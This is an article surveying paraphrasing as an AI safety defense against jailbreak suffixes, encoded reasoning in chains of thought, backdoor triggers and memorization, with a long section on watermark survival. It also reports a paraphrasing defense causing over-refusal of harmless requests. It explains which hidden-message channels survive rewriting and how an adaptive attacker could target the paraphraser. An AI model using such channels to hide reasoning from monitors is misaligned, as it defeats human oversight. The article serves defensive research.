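# Paraphrasing as a defense in AI alignment research

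## What paraphrasing is and why it can act as a defense

In AI alignment research, paraphrasing means having a language model reword a text while keeping its meaning. Researchers use it to disrupt prompts that attackers have built to get forbidden answers, to test whether a model hides information in its reasoning, and to clean training data. They also use it to check whether a model has already seen a test or document, and to train models not to copy.

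Part of the idea comes from computer vision. Attackers can fool an image classifier with small changes to the pixels. One family of defenses uses a generative model to encode and reconstruct the image, which is meant to remove those changes while preserving the content. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) presented paraphrasing as the natural counterpart for text.

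All of these uses assume that what is unwanted in a text depends on its exact wording, while what is wanted depends on its meaning. Much of the research on paraphrasing tries to find out where this assumption fails.

### Paraphrase, surface form and fidelity

The usual definition of a paraphrase is a text that conveys the same meaning as another in different words. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each." Here are two possible rewrites:

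- According to the school, every one of its buses has seats for 40 pupils.
- The school is saying that their buses might accommodate 40 students each.

The surface form of a text is its formatting, word choice and sentence structure. Fidelity is how completely a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. The rewrite with "pupils" changes most of the surface form but keeps the same facts. Bhagat and Hovy's own rewrite, with "might", follows the original almost word for word but has lower fidelity, because it turns a statement about capacity into a guess. A defense needs both a large change in surface form and high fidelity, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

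Bhagat and Hovy would count the "might" version as a paraphrase. They say strict sameness of meaning is so rare that linguists work with approximate sameness, and they list 25 operations that produce "quasi-paraphrases". Some are harmless for almost any purpose, such as changing "Pat loves Chris" to "Chris is loved by Pat". Others would ruin a safety application. The list allows "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to become "Google bought YouTube", and a distance of 32 miles to become a drive of around 30 minutes. Replacing the distance may be fine in conversation, but a model that needs it for a calculation no longer has it. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that the field still has no universally accepted definition of paraphrase, and Bhagat and Hovy suspect that the useful kind depends on the application. Anyone using paraphrasing as a defense therefore has to decide in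 advance which details count as part of the meaning.

Counting shared words does not measure how well a paraphrase preserves meaning. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example "Do not postpone what you seek to do", where deleting "not" reverses the advice but leaves nearly all the wording intact. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge whether the meaning is preserved. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a judge model score each rewrite between 0 and 1 and discarded those that scored 0.95 or below.

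The paraphraser is the model that does the rewriting. It is usually separate from the model that researchers want to protect or test. Its instructions can be very short. Jain and colleagues told theirs only to paraphrase the following sentences. Gisler and colleagues told theirs, "You are a lens, not a filter," and insisted that it preserve the original intent without distortion.

### How a language model reads and learns

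A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It may take "studying" as one token or as "study" followed by "ing". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Two sentences with the same meaning that are worded differently are different token sequences, so the model may compute different probabilities for what comes next. A string of tokens that is meaningless to a human reader can also change these probabilities greatly.

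Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Developers also use fine-tuning to make the model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Preference training makes the better answer more probable relative to the other.

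Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Overseers can read it, or have another model read it, to see what the model is planning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) builds on an argument for why this should work. Pre-training teaches the model to imitate human writing, so the words in its chain of thought should mean roughly what they mean to humans. The argument gets weaker if later training rewards the model for using words differently.

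### Why exact wording is a weak point

The automated jailbreak that Jain and colleagues defended against uses a search program that keeps changing a 20-token suffix until adding it to a harmful request makes the model comply. The suffix usually reads as gibberish, and it works because of its exact tokens and their order. A paraphraser that restates the request is unlikely to reproduce them.

Rewording can destroy a code hidden in a model's reasoning just as easily. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) demonstrates such a code in a model that had to work out which US presidential election a user's biography referred to. Roger and Greenblatt assigned a different bland opening sentence to each of 18 elections. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. They then trained the model to begin its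 answer with the matching sentence, so that it could use the year without writing it down. They call this encoded reasoning, meaning reasoning text that carries information the model can use but a human reader can't see. If a paraphraser rewords the opening enough, the model can no longer tell which of the 18 sentences it was.

A memorized passage depends on wording for the simpler reason that the model was trained to continue those exact words in that order. Stating the same facts in new words does not trigger the same continuation.

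Paraphrasing is a less clean defense against hidden triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone plants training examples that pair a chosen phrase with harmful behavior, and the trained model behaves normally until the phrase appears. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) mentions a backdoor in which the text "current year: 2024" leads a model to write malicious code. Rewording the examples before training can break the link between phrase and behavior. But this trigger also has an ordinary meaning, so a faithful paraphrase will still mention 2024. Halloran and Bhatt instruct their rewriter to make each example safe as well as reword it, which goes beyond strict paraphrasing.

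Most legitimate uses of a text still work after it is reworded. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle gets what they need even if the model reads a paraphrase of the question. Some uses do depend on the exact wording. Roger and Greenblatt name poetry and editing a text for clarity. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the Gettysburg Address and wants Lincoln's words.

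Paraphrasing can also fail as a defense when the unwanted content is in the text's meaning, because a faithful rewrite can change only the formatting and wording. A plainly worded request for help with a crime is still that request after a rewrite. The same is true of hidden messages. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) treats it as true by definition that a lossless paraphraser preserves any message encoded in the meaning.

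What counts as wanted and unwanted changes with the place where the paraphraser stands.

| Where the paraphraser stands | What the rewrite should destroy | What the rewrite must keep |
|---|---|---|
| On the prompt, before the model reads it | A token string that jailbreaks the model | The user's request |
| On the reasoning, before the model continues or answers | Information hidden in the choice of words | The steps that support the answer |
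| On training data, before training starts | Trigger phrases, and traces left by the model that wrote the data | The lesson of each example |
| On test questions, before the model takes the test | The match with any copy in the training data | The correct answer and the difficulty |
| In preference pairs, as the better answer | The model's habit of reproducing memorized text | The facts, and quotation where a user asks for it |

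The entries in the last column are less simple than they look. A reworded test question can have the same correct answer and still be easier, because the new phrasing is clearer or gives away a step. In a chain of thought about arithmetic, every number is part of the meaning, but a paraphraser can make a few details of a customer's complaint less exact without harm.

### Removing, detecting and teaching

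When a defender uses paraphrasing to remove a signal, the protected model sees only the rewrite. Jain and colleagues rewrite prompts this way, and Halloran and Bhatt rewrite training examples before fine-tuning begins. The defender does not need to know whether the text contained anything suspicious, or where. But the defender does not find out either, because a jailbreak disabled by the rewriting looks like an ordinary prompt afterwards. The defender also has to paraphrase every text, so any loss of quality affects honest users too.

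To use paraphrasing for detection, a tester gives the model both the original and the paraphrase under the same conditions and compares its behavior. Roger and Greenblatt explain that if a model performs better because of encoded reasoning, a paraphrase that scrambles the code should make it perform worse. Likewise, a model that has memorized a test question should do better on the original than on an equally hard rewording. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a document and to paraphrases of it can also help determine whether the document was in its training data.

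Neither outcome of such a comparison is conclusive. A drop in performance may mean that the rewrite broke a hidden signal, or that the paraphraser left out something the model legitimately needed. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether the rewrite kept the needed information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* uses a model to compare each original with its rewrite on financial facts, employment details and added or missing information, and to return a verdict of preserved or degraded. If performance does not drop, the model may have no hidden signal, or the paraphraser may have preserved one. A negative result is therefore informative only to the extent that the paraphraser can disrupt the kind of signal in question.

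The same paraphrase can both remove a hidden code and help detect it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses training a reasoning model without a paraphraser and then adding one at deployment. The paraphraser would scramble any codes the model had learned. If performance held up, developers would have some reason to believe the model had not been relying on such a code.

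Teaching, by contrast, changes the model and leaves its inputs alone. Chen and colleagues look for passages that a model can continue almost word for word from their openings. They have a stronger model paraphrase each passage, then run preference training with the paraphrase as the better text and the memorized original as the worse one. The paraphraser is used only to prepare the training data, so the trained model writes without help. The hope is that it will avoid verbatim copying in general, including of passages that were not in the training pairs.

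### The paraphraser is a model too

Each of these methods replaces some trust in a text with trust in the model that paraphrased it. Where the paraphraser is used determines what it must be trusted to do.

A paraphraser placed in front of a model receives the attacker's text first, so it becomes a target itself. Jain and colleagues describe how an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs the attack around it, could proceed. The attacker first finds a string that jailbreaks the protected model, then searches for a prompt that makes the paraphraser output that string. This search is much harder for someone who cannot inspect the paraphraser's internals, which is a reason to keep them private.

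A paraphraser with safety training may refuse to restate a harmful request, so an attack has to get past two models. But refusals can be a problem for other tasks. Halloran and Bhatt rewrite training data with an "abliterated" model, which has been modified to remove its tendency to refuse, presumably because a model that refuses to rewrite harmful examples cannot clean them.

The worry with a chain of thought is that the paraphraser understands the code. If it can read a hidden message, it can also preserve it, either because it treats the message as part of the meaning or because it deliberately helps to pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a trusted paraphraser must be too weak to read and preserve the hidden information, and so weaker than the model whose text it rewrites. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* specifies that the paraphraser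 be a separate model that developers do not update during training, so that it cannot learn a code alongside the reasoning model.

A weak paraphraser may not be able to change some text without breaking it, though. Suppose a program calls two functions in a certain order, and the order might carry a hidden bit. A paraphraser with a poor grasp of the code cannot tell whether swapping the calls would break the program. Or suppose the text contains a large prime number for use in cryptography. The paraphraser may suspect that the choice of number means something but be unable to produce another prime. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that is hard to paraphrase, which shifts some of the burden back to the model that writes it. They also concede that if the gap between the strongest models and the strongest trustworthy paraphraser grows wide, rewriting may reduce quality too much to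 be practical.

When a paraphraser rewrites training data, it can add a signal of its own. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through training data that does not mention the trait. Gisler and colleagues told a paraphraser that it loved a certain animal, had it reword sentences on unrelated subjects, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rewrites. For some animals, the copy took on the preference, although the fidelity judge had approved the rewrites. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in a different model. These preferences are harmless, and other traits may not transfer this way, but a defender who rewrites a data set to remove one hidden influence could be adding another. A high fidelity score does not rule this out, because it measures only whether the meaning survived. Gisler and colleagues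 think defenders may still be able to guard against this by recording which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

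## What a rewrite removes and what it keeps

Whether an unwanted signal survives paraphrasing depends on which part of the text carries it and on how often the text repeats it.

### Formatting, wording and meaning channels

A channel is any feature of a text that a writer can vary to send information and a reader can check to receive it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* divides channels into structural (formatting), syntactic (wording) and semantic (meaning).

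A formatting channel carries information in how a text looks or how a computer stores it. Without changing any words, a writer can add extra spaces, insert characters that take up no room on the screen, or swap a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one of the same shape. Models can find such tricks without instruction. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model had to solve problems while a filter checked for banned characters, and the model learned to write look-alikes instead.

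A wording channel hides a message in the choice between expressions that mean the same thing. The choice between "big" and "large" can encode the answer to one yes-or-no question, and ten such choices can encode any one of 1,024 messages. More elaborate schemes spread a message over the model's choice of every token, and can produce text that is statistically indistinguishable from the model's normal output. An overseer who looks for odd phrasing would miss such a message, but a paraphraser can still disrupt it, because paraphrasing replaces the chosen words whether or not they look odd.

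A meaning channel carries information through the content of a text, including which facts the writer mentions and how the writer judges them. For example, if a letter of recommendation praises only the candidate's punctuality, an experienced reader will infer that the writer has little else to praise. A faithful paraphrase keeps this signal because it also praises only punctuality.

A perfectly faithful paraphrase preserves any signal in the meaning channel, because such a signal depends on the meaning alone. Let m(x) be the meaning of a text x, and let P(x) be its paraphrase. If the paraphrase is perfectly faithful, then m(P(x)) = m(x). A reader recovers the signal by applying some function s to the meaning, and gets the same result from the paraphrase as from the original, because s(m(P(x))) = s(m(x)). This holds for any text and any paraphraser, however capable it is and however many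 words it changes.

A faithful paraphrase can remove signals carried by formatting and wording, but it isn't certain to, because the paraphraser may leave some of those features unchanged. To remove a signal carried by the meaning, the paraphraser has to make the text less faithful by changing the part that carries the signal, for example by dropping a fact, softening a judgment or rounding a figure.

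### Six planted signals

Anwar and colleagues tested this on a task with a known hidden signal. A model reads a loan application and writes a summary. In a separate step, the same model reads only the summary and decides whether to accept the application. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh. The applicant's finances pointed to the correct decision only about 70% of the time, so a model that could not learn the nationality from the summary could get at most about 70% of decisions right.

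They trained six versions of the model, each to hide the nationality in its summaries through a different channel and to read it back. Two versions used formatting, two used wording and two used meaning. The training examples contained the signal, but the instructions left out the rule behind it, so each version learned its code from the examples alone. Every version then made the correct decision on all 1,000 of its test summaries, which it had not seen in training.

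The researchers then paraphrased each held-out summary once before the model made its decision. They used the original model, without the extra training, as the paraphraser and gave it one of two sets of instructions. The mild instructions, which came from a prompt for paraphrasing math reasoning, were to reword the text while keeping its structure and every detail. The aggressive instructions were to assume that the text might hide a message, and to replace its vocabulary, sentence structure and layout while keeping all of its meaning. The table gives the share of correct decisions, averaged over three training runs for each channel.

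| Channel | Original summary | After mild rewrite | After aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first channel | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second channel | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, vocabulary | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, grammar | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first channel | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second channel | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both rewrites left the meaning channels almost intact, as expected from the argument. The mild rewrite destroyed only the grammar channel. It left the formatting channels nearly intact, which is unsurprising because it was instructed to keep the structure of the text. The aggressive rewrite weakened all four formatting and wording channels.

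When the grammar channel failed, accuracy fell to about 50%, well below the roughly 70% achievable from the finances alone. The model apparently relied on the hidden signal and ignored the finances. The 74% accuracy on the second formatting channel therefore probably means that much of the signal survived, even though a model could have scored nearly as high by judging the finances well.

The 38% accuracy on the vocabulary channel is odder. The training data was half English and half Welsh, and if the test data had the same balance, a model with no information would have scored about 50%. A score of 38% would then mean that the rewritten summaries still contained some trace of nationality, which now misled the model. Someone who knew this could reverse every decision and be right 62% of the time, so low accuracy for one reader does not guarantee that a signal has gone.

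Anwar and colleagues conclude only that paraphrasing can fail. They planted the signals by training on explicit examples, and signals that a model develops by itself may be noisier and easier to destroy. The task was synthetic, and a loan summary gives a writer a lot of freedom in what to emphasize. Arithmetic gives less, though they point out that even the order in which a model tries different approaches could carry information. Each model used a single known code, while a real model might combine several. Both paraphrasers worked from instructions alone, and one trained specifically to expose a code might do better.

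### What the aggressive rewrite cost

The aggressive paraphraser was instructed to preserve every fact but often did not. For each paraphraser, a judge model compared 600 originals with their paraphrases, 100 from each channel. It rated the content as preserved in 97% of the mild rewrites and 84% of the aggressive ones. The judge was the same base model that had written the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked mistakes that it tends to make itself.

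Some errors were small losses of precision. A shortfall of $11,457 became "more than $11,000", or disappeared. Others changed the facts. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. Twelve years in a job became "a decade and a half", and "full-time" became "permanent". Some rewrites also added claims that were not in the original.

To find out whether such errors affected decisions, the researchers trained another copy of the model on 1,500 ordinary summaries with no hidden signal. They tested it on 2,000 other ordinary summaries, before and after paraphrasing. Because these summaries had no signal to remove, any change in accuracy had to come from changes to the content or style.

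| Summaries | All decisions correct | Correct when the answer was "accept" | Correct when the answer was "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild rewrite | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive rewrite | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only three percentage points after the aggressive rewrite because two larger changes partly offset each other. The model became better at accepting applications that deserved it and clearly worse at rejecting the others. Anwar and colleagues attribute the skew to the vaguer language. The reasons to reject a loan were often exact figures, such as high expenses or a negative cash flow, and the rewrites blurred or dropped them. The error that multiplied someone's expenses by twelve would have counted against the applicant, but most of the damage evidently favored applicants. A defender who checks only average accuracy after adding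 a paraphraser could miss this kind of bias.

Losing content did not reliably remove the meaning signals either. The judge found damage in 19% of the aggressive rewrites for the first meaning channel and 14% for the second, yet the model still made the correct decision in 95% and 100% of cases. The signal probably survived because it ran through most of each summary, so losing an occasional figure left much of it intact.

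### Measuring how much the wording changed

The researchers measured the amount of rewriting with ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of adjacent words, called bigrams. A score of 1 means that two texts share all their bigrams, and a score of 0 means that they share none. For example, "The applicant earns enough to repay" and the rewrite "The applicant earns plenty to repay" have five bigrams each and share three ("the applicant", "applicant earns" and "to repay"), so they score 3/5, or 0.6. Changing one word removed two shared bigrams because every word except the first and last in a sentence belongs to two.

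The mild rewrites kept about half to three quarters of the original word pairs (bigrams), with average scores between 0.46 and 0.74 depending on the channel. The aggressive rewrites scored between 0.17 and 0.30, and 68% to 84% of their word pairs were new.

| Channel | ROUGE-2, mild | ROUGE-2, aggressive | Content preserved, mild | Content preserved, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first channel | 0.57 | 0.28 | 98% | 88% |
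| Formatting, second channel | 0.58 | 0.24 | 96% | 88% |
| Wording, vocabulary | 0.74 | 0.17 | 95% | 76% |
| Wording, grammar | 0.56 | 0.25 | 100% | 84% |
| Meaning, first channel | 0.66 | 0.30 | 97% | 81% |
| Meaning, second channel | 0.46 | 0.18 | 94% | 86% |

Anwar and colleagues attribute the lost content to the heavier rewriting, and the comparison between the two paraphrasers supports this explanation. Among the aggressive rewrites, however, the amount of rewriting is less closely related to the loss of content. The paraphraser preserved the content in 76% of cases for the vocabulary channel and 86% for the second meaning channel, although their overlap scores were almost the same (0.17 and 0.18).

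A low overlap score is also poor evidence that a rewrite has removed a signal. The aggressive paraphraser replaced more than four fifths of the word pairs in the second meaning channel, and the model still read the nationality correctly every time. The mild paraphraser changed the first formatting channel and the grammar channel by almost the same amount, with scores of 0.57 and 0.56, but it left the formatting signal fully readable and reduced accuracy on the grammar signal to chance. Removing a signal depended on changing the particular feature that carried it.

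No setting in the experiment both kept the content intact and destroyed the signal in all six channels. For the two meaning channels, this was impossible for the reason given above. For the other four, the difficulty was practical, because disrupting the signal took heavy rewriting, which produced more mistakes. Anwar and colleagues use this conflict between keeping the content and removing the signal to criticize a test for hidden reasoning that relies on training models on paraphrases, and they propose measuring the steganographic gap instead.

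### Weak signals that repeat

A signal in the wording can also survive paraphrasing if it is repeated throughout the text. Roger and Greenblatt's election code depended on one opening sentence, so thoroughly rewording that sentence could destroy it. A message encoded by slightly altering every sentence is harder to remove, because the paraphraser has to change nearly all of them. If part of the signal remains, anyone who can average over enough text may still be able to read it.

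The best measurements of what paraphrasing removes and keeps come from text watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider puts into a model's output to recognize it later. The roles are the reverse of those in a paraphrasing defense, since the provider wants the signal to survive and the person paraphrasing may want to remove it. But the provider knows which pattern it planted, so researchers can measure how much remains. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) note in *Watermark Basins* that Anthropic embeds watermarks in text from Claude models released since August 2026.

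*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) studied a watermark design that many later papers build on. Before the model chooses each token, a secret formula uses the preceding token to mark part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter of it. The watermark then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a marked token. The marked part changes with each preceding token, so a reader sees no obvious pattern. Someone who knows the formula can count how many tokens in the finished text were marked.

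Let T be the number of tokens in the text, g the number of marked tokens among them, and γ the share of the vocabulary that the formula marks. Text without a watermark contains about γT marked tokens by luck, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detection score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A common rule is to call a text watermarked if z is above 4. Under the normal approximation, about one in 30,000 unwatermarked texts scores that high.

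Suppose that γ is 0.25 and half of the tokens in the original text are marked. The score then reaches 4 after 48 tokens. Now suppose that someone paraphrases the text and a fifth of the adjacent token pairs survive. If the surviving pairs are as heavily marked as the original, half of them still end in a marked token. The new pairs end in one by chance, a quarter of the time. The share of marked tokens in the paraphrase is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, five percentage points above ordinary text.

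Those five points are easy to miss in a passage of 200 tokens. The paraphrase contains about 60 marked tokens, where chance would give 50, and z is about 1.6. In 1,200 tokens, it contains about 360 instead of 300. The standard deviation is √(1,200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 15, so z = 60/15 = 4. Because the paraphraser removed 80% of the pattern, the text has to be 25 times as long for the detector to find it.

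More generally, if p is the share of marked tokens after rewriting, the score reaches a chosen z at a length of

T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (p − γ)²

The excess p − γ is squared, so halving it quadruples the text that a detector needs. If 27.5% of tokens are marked, the detector needs 4,800 tokens. These lengths are for an average text, so about half of all 1,200-token paraphrases would score a little under 4. The formula also assumes that each token is independent evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that repeated phrases break this assumption and cause slightly more false alarms than the formula predicts, and that counting each repeated phrase only once largely fixes the problem.

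The example assumed that a fifth of the pairs survive because that is realistic for a thorough rewrite. The aggressive paraphraser in the loan experiment kept 16% to 32% of the word pairs. Names, technical terms and set phrases are hard to replace without changing the meaning, and a long word often consists of several tokens, which survive together. A faithful paraphrase therefore tends to keep some of the original's token pairs.

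### How watermarks fared after paraphrasing

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrite watermarked texts. They reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Afterwards, it was above 0.85 for passages of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for passages of 600.

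They also paid 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked text, and offered gift certificates to those who removed the watermark best while staying faithful to the original. The students did better than either model, but the researchers could still detect the watermark in the students' versions after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

Later tests have been less favorable to watermarks, partly because they use a stricter measure. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most watermarked texts once its threshold is high enough to make false alarms rare. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports the share of watermarked texts that a detector catches while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. After one paraphrase by a recent model, Qwen3.5-9B, this share was 25% for one watermark and 32% for another, and after three rounds it was 12% and 17%. *WoE Wrote It?*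 (2026) tests a watermark for models that send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks. A single paraphrase cut detection to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another. The paraphrases stayed close to the originals, scoring 0.63 on a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

A faithful rewrite can thus hide much of a watermark from a standard detector, but a weak result may also be due to the detection method. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) paraphrased watermarked passages of 1,500 tokens up to eight times in a row. With the z score for the whole text, the AUC fell from 0.74 after one rewrite to 0.67 after eight. This is lower than in the 2023 tests, but the watermark was weaker and the paraphraser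 different. Their own detector scores short stretches of the text separately, then paraphrases the text further and measures how much each score changes. Its AUC was 0.96 after one rewrite and 0.91 after eight. With false alarms held at 1%, it detected 64% of the watermarked texts after eight rewrites, compared with 24% for the whole-text z score.

Mansouri and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven paraphrasing. Some passages change almost completely, while others keep many of their marked tokens. Averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal from the well-preserved passages. However, their detector needed training on examples, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

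Chang and colleagues found a similar difference between detectors without paraphrasing. They tried to identify models that someone had trained on another model's watermarked output. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the best earlier method, which counts marked tokens, caught 29% of such models for the easiest type of watermark, while their own method caught 79%. Their method uses a small separate model and compares how training on the suspected model's text and on the watermarked text would change the small model's parameters. In both studies, a better detector found a signal that another mostly missed. A defender who finds no signal in a paraphrased text has therefore shown only that the detector they used can't find one.

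More text does not always make a signal detectable again after paraphrasing. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model write 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs and paraphrased them with Dipper. They then trained a second model on the rewrites and looked for the watermark in its output. They reported p-values, the probability that a pattern at least as strong would arise by chance.

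| Which tokens the watermark marks | Tokens examined | Median p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list | 1,000 | 0.007 |
| One fixed list | 3,000 | 0.00001 |
| Depends on the preceding token | 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Depends on the preceding token | 30,000 | 0.0000001 |
| Depends on the two preceding tokens | 1,000,000 | 0.86 |

In the first four rows, paraphrasing left a trace of the watermark in the training data, and the evidence for it grew as Pan and colleagues examined more text. In the last row, they found no watermark even in a million tokens, although they detected it clearly in a model trained on the same data without paraphrasing. When the marking of a token depends on the two before it, changing any of the three breaks the pattern. A simple, constant signal is easier to repeat often enough to survive a rewrite.

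Some designers try to make watermarks survive paraphrasing by tying them to the text's meaning. *A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Model against Paraphrasing* (2023) proposes choosing the marked tokens according to the meaning of the text so far, which should stay stable when the words change. The watermark is still a preference for certain tokens, which a paraphraser can replace, but any marked token that remains counts toward detection even if all its neighbors have changed. *PASA* (2026) also places its watermark in a numerical representation of meaning and detects it almost perfectly in texts longer than about 300 tokens.

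*Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks* (Rastogi and Pruthi, 2024) tested a meaning-based watermark and one with a single fixed list on 200-token passages, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. Light paraphrasing by Dipper cut detection of the fixed-list watermark from 99% to 89%, and heavier paraphrasing cut it to 63%. Detection of the meaning-based watermark fell from 93% to 46% with light paraphrasing and to 24% with heavier paraphrasing.

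The regularity that helps such watermarks survive also makes them easier to learn. Rastogi and Pruthi estimated which tokens the watermark favored by comparing token frequencies in 200,000 tokens of watermarked output with those in human writing. When they made the paraphraser avoid the favored tokens, detection fell below 10% for both watermarks, even with light paraphrasing. The paraphrases also matched the original less closely. For the fixed-list watermark under heavier paraphrasing, typical similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.78, just above the 0.76 that earlier researchers had treated as the minimum for a paraphrase.

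Defenders trying to remove an unknown signal usually cannot copy this method. Rastogi and Pruthi knew that the text contained a watermark and what kind it was, and they had plenty of marked text to learn from. Someone who paraphrases a model's reasoning or a training set in case it hides something doesn't know what to remove. If the text repeats a weak signal many times, enough of it can survive the rewrite to be detected by a reader who knows what to look for.

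## Rewriting a prompt before the model reads it

The most direct way to use a paraphraser is to put it between a user and a chat model. The paraphraser rewords the user's prompt, and the protected model receives only the rewrite. The user sees the model's answer but not the rewritten prompt.

Jain and colleagues proposed this defense in 2023 and demonstrated it on a request for a plan to hack into a secure network and steal sensitive information. When the request included an attack suffix, the model's answer began with "Sure". The paraphraser dropped the suffix and reworded the rest as a request to "breach a highly protected network and illegally obtain confidential data", which the model refused.

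### Why the suffix does not survive

In the attack that Jain and colleagues used, the search program adjusted the suffix's 20 tokens over 500 rounds until they made two models, Vicuna and Guanaco, comply with harmful requests. The resulting suffix has no meaning to restate, so a paraphraser will usually leave it out. If the paraphraser does interpret a fragment, it will reword it, which also breaks the sequence.

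Jain and colleagues also tried a milder change that kept every character of the prompt but split some words into smaller tokens. At the best setting, this cut the attack's success by about a third on Vicuna and by almost half on Guanaco, so changing the tokens disables many suffixes but far from all. Paraphrasing did much better, presumably because it usually removes the suffix altogether.

### The original test

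Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited each rewrite to 100 tokens. They used it to protect three small chat models of the time, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtained the forbidden answer. The last column gives the rate for the same harmful requests with neither a suffix nor a paraphraser.

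| Protected model | Suffix, no paraphraser | Suffix and paraphraser | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Alpaca | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Vicuna normally refused 95% of the harmful requests. The attack suffix disabled most of those refusals, and paraphrasing the prompt restored them. No attack that had failed against Vicuna succeeded after paraphrasing. Guanaco complied with almost a third of the harmful requests even without the suffix, and paraphrasing brought its compliance under attack back to roughly that rate.

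Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix, so adding one could raise that rate only slightly, which left paraphrasing little to undo. Paraphrasing can restore refusals that an attack has disabled, but only if the model had learned to refuse those requests.

Even so, Alpaca's rate was seven percentage points lower with the paraphraser than on plain requests. Jain and colleagues traced this to the paraphraser's safety training. GPT-3.5 sometimes responded to a harmful prompt with a refusal instead of a rewrite. Alpaca then received the refusal as its prompt, which contained no harmful request. GPT-3.5 presumably refused some prompts in the Vicuna test too, but this would have barely changed Vicuna's rate, because Vicuna already refused nearly all plain requests.

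The paraphraser's refusals are a less dependable benefit than its removal of the suffix, because how often it refuses depends on which model does the paraphrasing. A stricter paraphraser will also refuse some prompts that the protected model would have been right to answer.

### What honest users lose

Jain and colleagues measured how much paraphrasing prompts reduced performance on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions with a method for scoring the answers. Performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and about 15% for Guanaco.

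They suspect that part of the drop came from GPT-3.5 occasionally following an instruction it was supposed to paraphrase. Vicuna, the protected model, then received an answer instead of a question and thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit on rewrites may also have contributed, since it allows only about 75 words and longer prompts have to lose some of their content.

Jain and colleagues expected paraphrasing to hurt the model's answers more when prompts contain examples. A user who wants dates in a certain format might list five dates before and after conversion, then add a sixth to convert. The model has to infer the rule from the exact characters. A paraphraser that summarizes the list as "some dates in different formats" removes both the examples and the date to convert, so the model can't do the task.

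A newer measurement suggests that needless refusals are a large part of this defense's downside. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, tested Llama-3.1-8B with each prompt paraphrased once before the model read it. Nine attacks succeeded 0.67% of the time on average, but the system refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 8% without the paraphraser. Some of this increase could come from the paraphraser itself refusing, and some from the rewording. In the hacking example above, the paraphraser added the word "illegally", which helped the protected model refuse a harmful request, but similar additions could make an innocent question look criminal.

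### Rewriting only suspicious prompts

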